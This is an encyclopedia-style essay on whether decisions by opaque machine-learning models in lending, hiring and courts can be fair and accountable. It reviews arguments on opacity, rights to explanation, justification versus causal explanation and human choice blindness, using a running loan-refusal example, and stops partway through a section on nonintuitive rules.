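# Whether decisions made by machine-learning models too complex to understand can be fair and accountable

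## What is the claim that fairness and accountability conflict with machine learning?

In machine learning, a computer fits a rule to records of past cases instead of following one written by hand. Lenders, employers, insurers, tax offices and courts use such rules to help decide who gets a loan or an interview, whom to inspect and whom to release before trial. The most capable rules combine so many inputs in so many ways that no one, including the engineers who built them, can follow the whole calculation. Many philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists think this conflicts with fairness and accountability, because people who are denied a loan or a job expect reasons and expect somebody to answer for the decision. If nobody can follow the calculation, it is unclear who could give the reasons. Others think that the conflict is avoidable, or that it rests on a mistaken idea of what fairness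 requires.

### Written rules and learned models

When a lender uses a written rule, its staff first discuss what the rule should be. They might decide that an applicant needs two years of steady income and debts below a third of that income, and a programmer then turns the policy into software. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, contrast this with what they call predictive optimization, in which the lender picks a target, such as repayment, and the computer works out from past loans which facts about borrowers predict it and how much each fact should count. Staff no longer debate how to weigh income against debt, and any debate they have is about which target to choose.

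The result is a *learned model*, a rule for turning inputs into outputs that a computer has fitted to data and no person wrote. In outline, the lender collects records of past borrowers, each showing what was on file on the day of application (income, debts, card use, time at the same address) and whether the borrower repaid. It sets aside some of the records, say a fifth, for testing. The computer predicts the outcomes for the rest, measures its error, changes the model slightly to reduce that error, and repeats. After too many rounds, the model fits quirks of those particular borrowers and predicts badly for new ones, so engineers watch the error on the records set aside for testing and stop when it begins to rise. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, points out that most of these procedures take the best available step at each stage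 and do not guarantee the best model overall. He compares the work to engineering, where people use judgment and intuition to reach something good enough.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's model, *f*, uses the facts in her file, *x*, to estimate the probability that she will repay, and gives *f*(*x*) = 0.40. The lender lends only when *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.50, so it refuses her.

Only *f* comes from the data. The threshold is a written rule that somebody can defend. If the lender gains *g* when a borrower repays and loses *l* on a default, lending is profitable on average when the chance of repayment exceeds *l*/(*g* + *l*). A threshold of 0.50 therefore suits a lender whose gain and loss are equal, and a lender whose loss is four times its gain would need 0.80. An applicant can follow this explanation of the threshold, but it is harder to explain to her why *f* put her chance of repayment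 at 0.40.

A prediction about the future is not true or false of one person in the way that a diagnosis is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* uses reoffending as an example. If a score means that seven in ten people with that score will reoffend, it can be accurate even though a particular person with that score never does. Likewise, if the lender's model is accurate, about 40 of every 100 applicants who score 0.40 would repay. The woman may well be one of the 40, but she cannot prove it without getting the loan.

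### What fairness and accountability mean

Fairness here means basing decisions about people on relevant grounds and not putting any group at an unjustified disadvantage. A lender can meet one of these requirements while failing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction between them to the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who observed that what a person is due sometimes, but not always, depends on how others fare.

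An individual can complain of unfairness without comparing her treatment with anyone else's. In the encyclopedia's example, the training data happen to contain several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. The model may then count the name against the next Jamila, who is a good credit risk. She can object that her name has nothing to do with repaying loans, even if every other applicant gets the loan they deserve. A group complaint does require a comparison. For example, the complaint might be that the lender turns away creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, which no single applicant's file could establish. Some scholars would keep the word "fairness" for comparative complaints and call Jamila's a matter of justice, but the literature on algorithms covers both.

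Barocas and colleagues warn that work on fairness between groups has crowded out the question of what decision-makers owe individuals. They observe that firms can equalise their decisions across demographic groups relatively easily, and without showing that they ought to be deciding in this way. The claim that machine learning conflicts with fairness rests mainly on the question about individuals, which here is what the lender owes the woman with the score of 0.40, whatever her group.

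Drawing on the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, Barocas and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a lender's decision can be arbitrary. The lender may be inconsistent, so that the same application would be approved one day and refused another. A fixed model largely removes this fault. A decision can also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for its basis, however consistently it is applied, as when a coach picks a running team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. A learned model has some defence here too, because it gives weight to a fact only so far as that fact helps to predict repayment, whereas sneaker colour does not help to win races. Much of the dispute is about whether "it helps to predict" is a good enough reason to give to the person refused. Barocas and colleagues point out that people may also want a decision to rest only on relevant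 factors, and want to be able to understand and contest it.

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to answer for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For the loan, the lender would answer to the applicant, a regulator or a court. This is separate from fairness, since a lender might treat everyone well and still refuse to answer to anybody. Worries about computers and accountability are older than machine learning. De Laat recalls four obstacles that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in the 1990s: many people have a hand in any large system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people are tempted to blame the computer, and software developers decline responsibility for their products. He adds opacity as a fifth.

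### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is any condition that keeps someone from knowing how a decision was reached. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds that people often confuse.

Secrecy is the most familiar reason people can't find out how a model makes decisions. A lender, for example, knows how its model works, or could find out, but won't say because competitors might copy the model or applicants might learn to game it.

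Technical illiteracy would remain a barrier even if the lender published every line of code and every number in the model. Reading such material is a specialist skill, so to understand it, most applicants would need training or an expert to act for them.

Experts also cannot understand models this complex. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and the scale and style of human reasoning. "High dimensions" means that the model handles a great many inputs at once, and that the effect of each can depend on the values of the others. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion different combinations. A person copes with such variety by sorting it into a few meaningful categories, such as "steady earner" or "overstretched". The fitting procedure does not need these categories and keeps whatever arrangement of numbers reduces the error. One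 of Burrell's examples, a network that recognises handwritten digits, does not divide the task as a person might, into looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

An expert with full access to the lender's model could repeat every step and arrive at 0.40, but could not explain in terms much shorter than the calculation why the answer was 0.40 and not 0.55. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas call this inscrutability. They distinguish it from nonintuitiveness, where people can read a rule but can find no sensible reason for it.

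Disclosure, then, removes only secrecy. It is also necessary for addressing illiteracy and complexity, since an expert cannot study a hidden model, but illiteracy also calls for skill, and complexity calls for a different model or a new way of understanding the current one. De Laat reaches a similar result by starting from the opposite presumption, that everything should be public, and testing it against the objections. Full disclosure works well for sites that rank hotels and restaurants. The formula is essentially a weighted sum of guests' ratings, which anyone can understand, and a hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms. A guest's rating of the food is also part of what the ranking is about. A history of credit-card use, by contrast, is not part of repaying a loan but only a way to predict it, so a reader of the disclosed model sees that card use counts without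 seeing why it should. De Laat concludes that oversight bodies should have full access but the public normally should not, and that developers should prefer understandable models even if they are somewhat less accurate.

### From opacity to conflict

To conclude from a model's opacity that its decisions cannot be fair or accountable, one must also argue that the missing reasons matter and that those reasons will stay missing.

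Engelfriet (2025) makes the legal part of the argument in *An Uninterpretable Right*. He argues that the rights to an explanation in two European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, reassure people but mislead them, because legal and machine reasoning do not match. A legal explanation presupposes that a person can follow how the facts led to the result (causal intelligibility) and that the result was right under some standard (normative justification). Most modern machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. They provide statistical inferences, such as that loan applications like this one have tended to end in default.

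Engelfriet also doubts that technical methods can close the gap. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The lender might tell the woman that she would have scored 0.50 if her debts had been 2,000 lower. That may be true of the model and useful to her, but it does not show that the lender was right to draw the line there for someone in her position. Engelfriet does not think the case law solves the problem either. The EU's Court of Justice held in its *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling that explanations under the GDPR must be understandable, but it excluded the disclosure of in-depth technical information (Metikoš 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet*). An explanation can be understandable without justifying the decision, so Engelfriet proposes the "legitimacy bridge", a four-part test of whether an explanation is legally adequate, which ties transparency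 to justification.

In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2024) also argue that human and automated decisions differ so much that generated explanations are an insufficient and even risky safeguard. They urge regulators to reconsider the right to explanation.

This is a strong case against relying on explanations, but it is narrower than a case against complex models. Engelfriet accepts that explanations may help people audit a system, and denies only that they can provide legal accountability. A lender could also try to justify itself without following the model's calculation, by defending its choice of target, its data, its threshold and the model's record. That would defend the scheme, but it is harder to say whether it would also answer the woman who asks about her own refusal.

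David Weinberger, a philosopher and writer on technology, thinks that in many cases the reasons for a model's decisions must remain unavailable. In a 2022 KMWorld column, *AI's ways of being immoral*, he sorted the moral objections to machine learning by whether they belong to the technology itself. He argued that inexplicability does, but that the power of large corporations, the manipulation of users and the loss of privacy do not, since plenty of models involve none of them. People use machine learning to find correlations too obscure or too complex for them to notice, so he wrote that the complexity is "indeed essential to machine learning". Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, adds that what a model learns from data "will not be constrained by what human beings can understand".

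This argument is based on the purpose of machine learning, and it does not establish how much complexity any particular task needs. Predicting repayment from a few dozen facts may need very little. Weinberger claims only that models tend towards inexplicability if people leave them alone, and that some useful models have some inexplicable elements. He does not conclude that such models cannot be fair, and he notes that people can check for certain kinds of bias without knowing what caused them. In an earlier essay, reported in Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions*, he proposed that society should govern what systems optimise for, such as a car's speed or its safety, and stop asking for an account of each decision.

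### The argument in three premises

Put together, these strands make an argument that is stronger than any one of them:

1. A decision about a person is fair, and somebody can properly answer for it, only if it rests on reasons that the person, or someone acting for her, can understand.
2. The most capable learned models do not supply such reasons.
3. Nobody can remove the complexity responsible for this without losing what makes the models useful.

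It follows that an institution must choose between the most capable models and decisions that are fair and accountable. Without the claim about complexity, the argument would show only that today's models have defects, which engineers could try to fix.

The word "reasons" can mean what caused the output or what justifies the decision. Burrell's account of complexity concerns causes, whereas Jamila's complaint and much of Engelfriet's case concern justification. The argument holds only if "reasons" keeps one meaning throughout, because showing that nobody can trace the causes of a score does not show that nobody can justify the refusal.

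Each of the main replies denies a premise. Advocates of interpretable models, which a person can follow from input to output, deny that removing complexity necessarily loses anything important. Those who generate explanations after a model has made its decision deny that capable models leave people without understandable reasons. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that people can interpret, even if they are incomplete.

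The remaining replies deny that fairness and accountability depend on understandable reasons. Supporters of outcome testing would look for unfairness by comparing a model's decisions and errors across groups. Those who would place duties on organisations hold that a lender can answer for how it built, tested and used a model. One of them, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, also denies that the systems are inscrutable. Defenders of a right to challenge decisions say that a rejected applicant needs a real chance to show that the refusal was wrong and have it reversed, which may require much less than an explanation of the model. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) challenge the premise directly in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

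## Why would a fair decision have to be one that people can understand?

Many people find the first premise obvious, and some legislators have acted on it. The European Union gives people a right to learn about the logic of certain automated decisions, and the United States has no general right of this kind but requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Philosophers have had more trouble saying what purpose giving reasons serves. A lender that rejects an applicant without explanation may still have made the right decision, so defenders of the premise have to show what she, or anyone else, loses by not knowing why.

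### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. and nobody ever tells him the charge. He therefore cannot appeal, and because he does not know the rules either, he could not have avoided arrest. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to further them within an institution. It includes having some say in the rules (representation), planning one's conduct to meet them (agency), and getting mistakes and unfair treatment put right (accountability).

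Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can give explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably reject.

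On the account of rights that she takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, these premises establish a right to explanation. They are not specific to computers, so a government office whose rules nobody can discover would also violate the right.

One objection to the third premise is that people need only evidence that something went wrong. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skill service jobs that included personality tests in their applications, and he got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator. Most people who score red have no lawyer in the family, and Vredenburgh argues that the score alone would tell them little, because they could not see what was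 wrong with the test until they knew why the employer thought it relevant. The example supports her only in part, since Behm's father managed to complain without an explanation, and other applicants are worse placed because they lack a lawyer. Vredenburgh partly meets this point by including in her right access to free experts and advocates, who would help people much as caseworkers help those who claim benefits.

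Vredenburgh allows the lender to keep deciding with a complex model and to explain its decisions with a simpler approximation. For representation and accountability, the woman with the score of 0.40 should learn which rules the lender applies and the main reasons for them. For agency, she needs reliable generalisations about what leads people to repay, so that she can become a better risk. Vredenburgh distinguishes these facts about borrowers from the causal history of a particular decision.

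That concession is meant to make the requirement less burdensome, but a simplified rule might not help the person refused. Vredenburgh's evidence that it can is Robodebt, the Australian government's automated search for overpaid benefits. The system divided a person's income for the year evenly among the fortnights. Someone who earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 500 every fortnight, and so to have claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without learning any more about how the system had handled their own case.

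But averaging is a one-line rule that anyone can check against their payslips. A learned model may have no such rule to publish, and a simplified version of it may be wrong about the case in dispute. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes permit only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations. She would forbid such a process if it imposes serious harms or decides on things people are entitled to, and gives them no chance to learn how to meet its rules. If it provides benefits, a rougher explanation may be enough. Credit can belong to either category, and she thinks its importance depends on the society. Being refused a loan matters more where poorer people need to borrow to get an education. A personal explanation matters less where lenders use several different scoring models.

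### Power that the public can check

Vredenburgh's right belongs to the person refused. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives the claim mainly to the political community, for reasons that have to do with power:

1. People who govern others must do so legitimately, within known limits and subject to challenge, and with authority from those they govern.
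2. They meet that standard only if a reasonably competent member of the community can find out whether they meet it.
3. Nobody can find this out unless those in power can explain how they decide.

To support the second premise, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. The draw really did select this constable, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give the constables authority and failed. He similarly argues that people who cannot tell whether the powerful are treating them as equals do not stand in equal relations with them.

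Lazar mostly wants explanations of whole decision systems. The public should be able to learn which rules a system applies, whether its data are proper evidence, whether a trivial change in a file would reverse the result, and which people made the choices behind it. Those in power need only be able to explain these things when asked, and if publishing an explanation would help people game the system, elected representatives can receive it on the public's behalf. Lazar says outright that this does not require a detailed account of how an inscrutable model works.

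His argument therefore doesn't rule out such models, but he considers it a drawback that people can't understand them. He compares a community that relies on them to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

It is less clear that a lender governs anybody. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions, and his main examples are public agencies and social media companies. A bank whose customers can try many others fits this definition poorly. A credit-scoring company whose scores every bank uses fits it better, because it largely settles who can borrow.

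Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients rightly prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand. He answers that researchers can test drugs in trials, that patients in a good health system have grounds to trust their doctors, and that doctor and patient want the same thing. He thinks these conditions often fail where institutions use computers to exercise power. In the loan case, the lender sees whether accepted borrowers repay but never learns whether the woman would have. It could find out how often people like her repay by lending to a random sample of applicants who score below 0.50, so the obstacle is mostly expense. The difference in interests is harder to remove, because a mistaken refusal that loses the lender a small profit may leave her without a home.

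### Deciding for appropriate reasons

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) observe that many scholars prefer transparent systems but have no widely accepted account of why. They propose that decision-makers owe *duties of consideration* to the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic and concern the handling of evidence, and others are practical. The paper's discussion of evidence covers accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and the use of morally inadmissible evidence.

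Applied to the loan, the argument might go like this:

1. The lender owes the woman a decision based on appropriate reasons, so it must weigh the relevant evidence about her and disregard what it has no business using.
2. If nobody understands the model, the lender may be unable to tell whether it has done so.
3. The lender therefore has a weighty reason not to use the model.

This duty applies while the lender is deciding. The lender could breach it even if the woman never asked for a reason, and a clear letter afterwards would not repair the breach. The decision-maker is therefore the person who most needs to understand, whereas the first premise is about the person affected or someone acting for her. Behrends and colleagues say only that automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and what they call a weighty consideration might still be outweighed.

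A lender could reply that it can meet the evidential duties without understanding *f*, by testing the model's accuracy on past borrowers and deleting race and religion from the data. Accuracy testing partly meets these duties. Deletion does less to meet them, because a model can often reconstruct race from postcodes and shopping habits, and a lender that cannot follow the calculation will have to check for this in some other way.

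Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that reasons have value even when they don't help catch mistakes. Writing about government agencies, they say that giving people adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting them as agents. They also worry that inscrutable predictions will, over time, shrink the part of public life that people can explain. Of all these views, this one comes closest to the first premise as it stands, since it faults an unexplained decision even when the decision is correct and nobody wants to appeal it. It is also the hardest to weigh against other considerations. Suppose an inscrutable model would approve a thousand more creditworthy people a year than one people can understand. Rejecting it on these grounds means judging that respect for the agency of those it refuses matters more than a thousand loans,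 and it is not obvious how anyone would settle that.

### What caused a decision and what justifies it

When someone asks why a bank declined her card application, she wants reasons that would justify the decision, as well as what caused it. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) thinks the whole worry about opacity arises because people expect one another to justify what they do and expect the same of machines.

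In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification* is the case for accepting it. A chemist may guess a molecule's structure in a dream and then prove it in the laboratory. Similarly, a judge may reach a verdict through intuition and bias, then defend it on legal grounds in the written judgment. Nobody expects the judge to provide a record of the brain activity that led to the verdict. Górski thinks that technical explanations of credit scores often give consumers something like such a record.

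In the loan example, an explanation and a justification can each exist without the other. Suppose an engineer traces the whole calculation and finds that the woman's three changes of address lowered her score from 0.52 to 0.40. The woman now knows why she was refused, but nobody has shown that a lender should count house moves against her. She may have moved each time for a better job, while most past borrowers who moved that often were behind with the rent.

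Suppose a lender refuses a loan because of a model's score, and nobody can trace how the model produced it. An underwriter then reads the file and finds that the repayments would take 70 per cent of the applicant's income, well above a limit that the lender has published and can defend. The refusal was right under the lender's standards, even though no one knows which information in the file led to the score.

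Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives a similar example from chess. He imagines choosing a move because it makes the board look more balanced, when it also happens to be the best move available. The move is justified, but not by his explanation, so nobody should take his advice about the next one. Similarly, the underwriter's finding shows that this refusal was justified, but it gives no one confidence in the lender's next hundred refusals.

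Górski concludes that consumers need "justifiable AI". By this he means that the lender should set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and connect them to the result by an argument that the applicant and a supervisory body can follow. He compares a bank that buys a score from an agency to a court that hears an expert witness. A Polish court is not bound by the expert's opinion, and it cannot merely report in its judgment that an expert has decided. He also relies on guidance endorsed by the European Data Protection Board, under which a company should state what categories of data it uses, why they are pertinent, how it builds a profile from them and how it uses the profile in the decision. A lender could do all this without explaining the model's internal workings.

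Part of his evidence comes from earlier studies he took part in. Lawyers looked at texts in which software had marked the passages that most influenced a classification, and they were unsure what to make of them. Tax lawyers found such output quite unlike their usual material. This counts against giving people raw technical explanations, though lawyers are not typical borrowers.

Górski conflates justification with what he calls actionable knowledge. A person can have one without the other, as with the counterfactual explanations discussed earlier. Advice that would get the woman the loan does not show that the refusal was right, and a sound justification may give her nothing she can act on.

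A more serious problem is that a lender can decide first and then pick facts to justify the decision. With thirty facts on file, it will nearly always find some that count against the applicant. Górski himself suggests that language models could draft the justifications, but he warns that the results may be convincing and false. Lazar is wary of justification on its own for a related reason. It can show that a decision was permissible, but not how those in power reached it or whether they had the right to make it.

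The woman therefore needs some assurance that the lender really decides cases on the grounds it states. If the lender says it refused her because she couldn't afford the repayments, it should also refuse other people who can't afford theirs, and approve people who differ from her only in that respect. Checking this takes some causal knowledge of how decisions change when files change, which people can get without following the calculation.

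### Who needs to understand what

The first premise is satisfied if "someone acting for her" understands the reasons, and it matters a great deal who that is. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, noted that the debate had focused on explanations for the people subject to decisions, and that some scholars had criticised this focus for neglecting the public.

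A loan applicant is usually the person least equipped to judge the reasons for a decision. Robbins imagines telling her that her ratio of debt to income counted against her. She would find this interesting, but she could not say whether such a ratio should justify rejecting an application, because that takes knowledge of lending. But she is better placed than anyone to check the facts. If the lender shows her the data it used, she can spot a wrong salary or a default that belongs to someone with a similar name.

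A loan officer who uses a model needs to know why it gave a particular applicant her score. An officer who knows only that the model is right 85 per cent of the time cannot tell whether it is wrong about her. For Robbins, the moral purpose of an explanation is to keep a responsible person in control, able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output, so he would give the explanation to the system's user. In medicine the user is the doctor, who can read a heat map of a brain scan that would mean nothing to the patient.

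A regulator overseeing thousands of cases needs to know what target the lender chose, what data it used, where it set the threshold and who bears the errors. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, place justification at this level, as a defence of using the model at all, for everyone it may affect. Experts test the model and the public receives assurance that they have done so properly, much as lay people rely on scientists. The burden of proof falls on the developer and the lender, whereas an applicant who contests her own refusal must find the error herself. Huang and Grote acknowledge an opposing view, which they attribute to Dishaw, that justifying an algorithmic decision means conveying the reasons for that particular decision.

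A court has to settle a single dispute between two parties who disagree about what happened. It must establish the lender's grounds for acting and whether the law allows them, so it needs both the causal account and the justification. It can order disclosure and appoint experts, which is enough to overcome secrecy, which Müller calls *shallow opacity*, but not to explain a model that no expert understands.

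The requirement that an applicant be able to understand a decision is easier to meet when she can get more help. If she must follow the reasons unaided, even a short formula with logarithms fails, and so does much of tax law. When a team of specialists may act for her, a model fails only if the specialists can't understand it.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Karlan and Kugelberg deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases. They argue that three versions of this right are unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power must rest on reasons all citizens could accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. Explanations would be poorly targeted if, for instance, a lender had chosen a bad threshold, because one competent audit would find that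 mistake, while explanatory letters to ten thousand applicants might not reveal it.

Karlan and Kugelberg grant that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision about an individual, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. But rarity does not seem to rule out a right. Most criminal convictions may be sound, yet defendants have a right to appeal because nobody can identify the unsound ones beforehand. The same reasoning supports a right to an explanation for a refused loan, as long as explanations would expose the bad refusals and nothing less burdensome would. Whether those conditions hold is a question of evidence, and the evidence could support Karlan and Kugelberg's view.

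They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. A finance ministry may set taxes with an economic model that few taxpayers could follow, and hardly anyone claims a right to have it explained. One reply is that the tax, once set, applies to everybody under a published rule, while the lender uses its model to judge one woman, and the result affects only her. This reply suits Vredenburgh better than Lazar, who is concerned with whole systems. Lazar could accept the comparison and ask the ministry to explain itself too.

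Robbins instead rejects the principle that AI systems as such must be explicable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the particular decision and the harm it might do. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but does not mind if she starts to dance and cannot say why, and it would be absurd to require that children be explicable. In his view, no explanation is needed from a bank's fraud detector that locks a card until the customer confirms a purchase, or from a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The program recognised cardiac arrests with 93 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins reasons that if the program misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. That is true as long as the operator does not take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

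None of this helps the lender, because Robbins counts a loan refusal among the decisions that require an explanation, and he concludes that opaque machine learning should not make them. He also argues that explaining the model would not justify using it. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could have a programmer write them down as ordinary rules instead of using machine learning.

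The last step of the argument needs more support. A lender may know that income, debts and past repayments are proper grounds for a lending decision, and that religion is not, without knowing how much weight to give a debt of 2,000 relative to four years in the same job. The model learns those weights from the data. But people approve considerations one at a time, and a complex model combines them, so its decision may depend on an interaction between a dozen acceptable facts that nobody has considered, let alone approved.

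### Are human deciders any easier to understand?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque models apply a double standard, because they demand a kind of transparency from machines that they never ask of people. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli groups human beings with the most complex networks, as systems whose operations nobody can understand or even meaningfully inspect. People get by with explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. For example, someone might say that a judge passed a light sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and wanted to rehabilitate him. This explanation leaves out nearly everything that happened in her head, but Zerilli thinks it is often enough for assessing whether the decision was justified, provided that it also tracks how she behaves.

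Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, so position had a large effect. No shopper mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

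In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 13 per cent of those trials. On many of the others, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected woman had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers called this effect *choice blindness*.

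Attractiveness may be a special case, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They had 160 people rate statements on a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When the participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said.

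The people in these experiments had nothing at stake, whereas a loan officer has a file, a written policy and a supervisor. The experiments show that a sincere reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but not that human decisions lack justification. A supervisor can check the officer's stated reason against the file, whatever actually caused her decision. But a lender that defends its officers this way can defend its model the same way.

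The double-standard objection therefore succeeds against anyone who accepts an officer's own account of a decision but demands a complete causal history of a model's. It is much weaker against Vredenburgh, because the right to explanation she defends also applies to opaque bureaucracies. Lazar replies that an institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike, all without examining anyone's private motives. He asks the same of institutions that use computers. Müller adds that people already expect more justification from one another in high-stakes settings such as courts than in everyday life.

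### Cross-examination and repeated error

Equal standards might still require different safeguards, because people and models go wrong in different ways. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that lawyers can depose and cross-examine a human decision-maker, while a model produces no testimony. If an officer blames the woman's low income, a lawyer can ask why the officer approved someone poorer last week. The officer may invent an answer, but other files can contradict it, and the bank can discipline an officer who lies. Officers who know this have a reason to be careful. Nobody can discipline a model, so the people who chose and run it have to answer the questions and face the penalties.

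But a model is easier to test than an officer. A tester can resubmit the woman's file with her debts 2,000 lower and see the new score. An officer would remember the first application or be in a different mood. *Beyond Explanation* also argues that people should have the means to test automated decisions, partly because of this precision and partly because a model that decides thousands of cases identically produces patterns that can be verified.

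The same uniformity can do harm. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral problem in itself. An employer who picks on a whim among good candidates does not necessarily wrong the others, who can apply elsewhere. But when many institutions use the same model, or models trained on the same data, a quirk in the model can exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.

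If five lenders each wrongly refuse one in five creditworthy applicants, and their officers err independently, the chance that all five refuse the same creditworthy person is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use one model with the same error rate, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. Human errors are never fully independent, and the first figure would be far higher in a town where every banker distrusts the same families. The harm added by a shared model therefore depends on how varied the human decisions were before.

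Lazar sees a similar concentration of power in COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Previously, an individual could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that makes the score could do so by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

Repeated error is a good reason to treat a widely shared model more strictly than a single officer, but it does not by itself establish a right to explanation. Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness, so that the same people are not refused everywhere. The woman might then get her loan from the third bank without ever learning why the first refused her. Without the randomness, five lenders might refuse her, and she could not tell whether each had found something wrong with her application or one model had made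 the same mistake five times.

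## What makes a learned model hard to understand, and is the difficulty permanent?

According to the second premise, the most capable models do not supply reasons that a person can understand. This could be because they are inscrutable (too complex to follow) or because they are nonintuitive (possible to follow, but without apparent sense). Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that critics of machine learning have confused these two faults. If a lender replaced an inscrutable model with a three-line rule that included a deduction for owning a green car, applicants could follow the rule but still wouldn't know what green cars have to do with debt.

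### Rules too complex to follow

Selbst and Barocas relate inscrutability to four mathematical properties. The first is linearity, which means the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. If every extra 1,000 of debt lowers the woman's score by 0.02, she can work out in her head that another 5,000 would lower it by 0.1. In a nonlinear model, the first 5,000 might barely lower her score and the next 1,000 might lower it a great deal.

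A relationship is monotonic if it always runs in the same direction; for example, a higher income never hurts. It is continuous if a small change in an input never makes the output jump. A real credit scorecard that Winnie Taylor described in 1980 had neither property in how it scored time at an address. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points, those there for six months to about a year and a half got 30, and those there for up to about three and a half years got 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. An applicant who applied a day after the six-month mark instead of a day before it lost nine points.

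Dimensionality is the number of variables in the model. People can graph the score against income, or draw a surface for income and debt together, but nobody can picture thirty variables at once. Having many variables makes a model hardest to understand when they interact. Thirty facts that each add or subtract fixed points are not difficult to follow, because the reader can consider them one at a time. But if the effect of moving house depends on age, income and type of job, the reader has to consider them all together.

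These properties matter because they affect whether a person can run the model in their head, which the computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls simulatability. A model is completely simulatable for a loan officer if she can work out the score it would give any file, and partially simulatable if she knows only that the score falls as debts rise. Selbst and Barocas treat simulatability as a minimum requirement for understanding. An officer who can predict every score may still not know why the model scores people that way.

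### Rules that people can read but not explain

Anyone can read the residence bands in Taylor's scorecard, but it is much harder to explain why someone who has just moved should be a better risk than someone who has been settled for two years. A reader might guess that people who have just moved have recently satisfied a landlord, but that would sound reasonable whether or not it was true.

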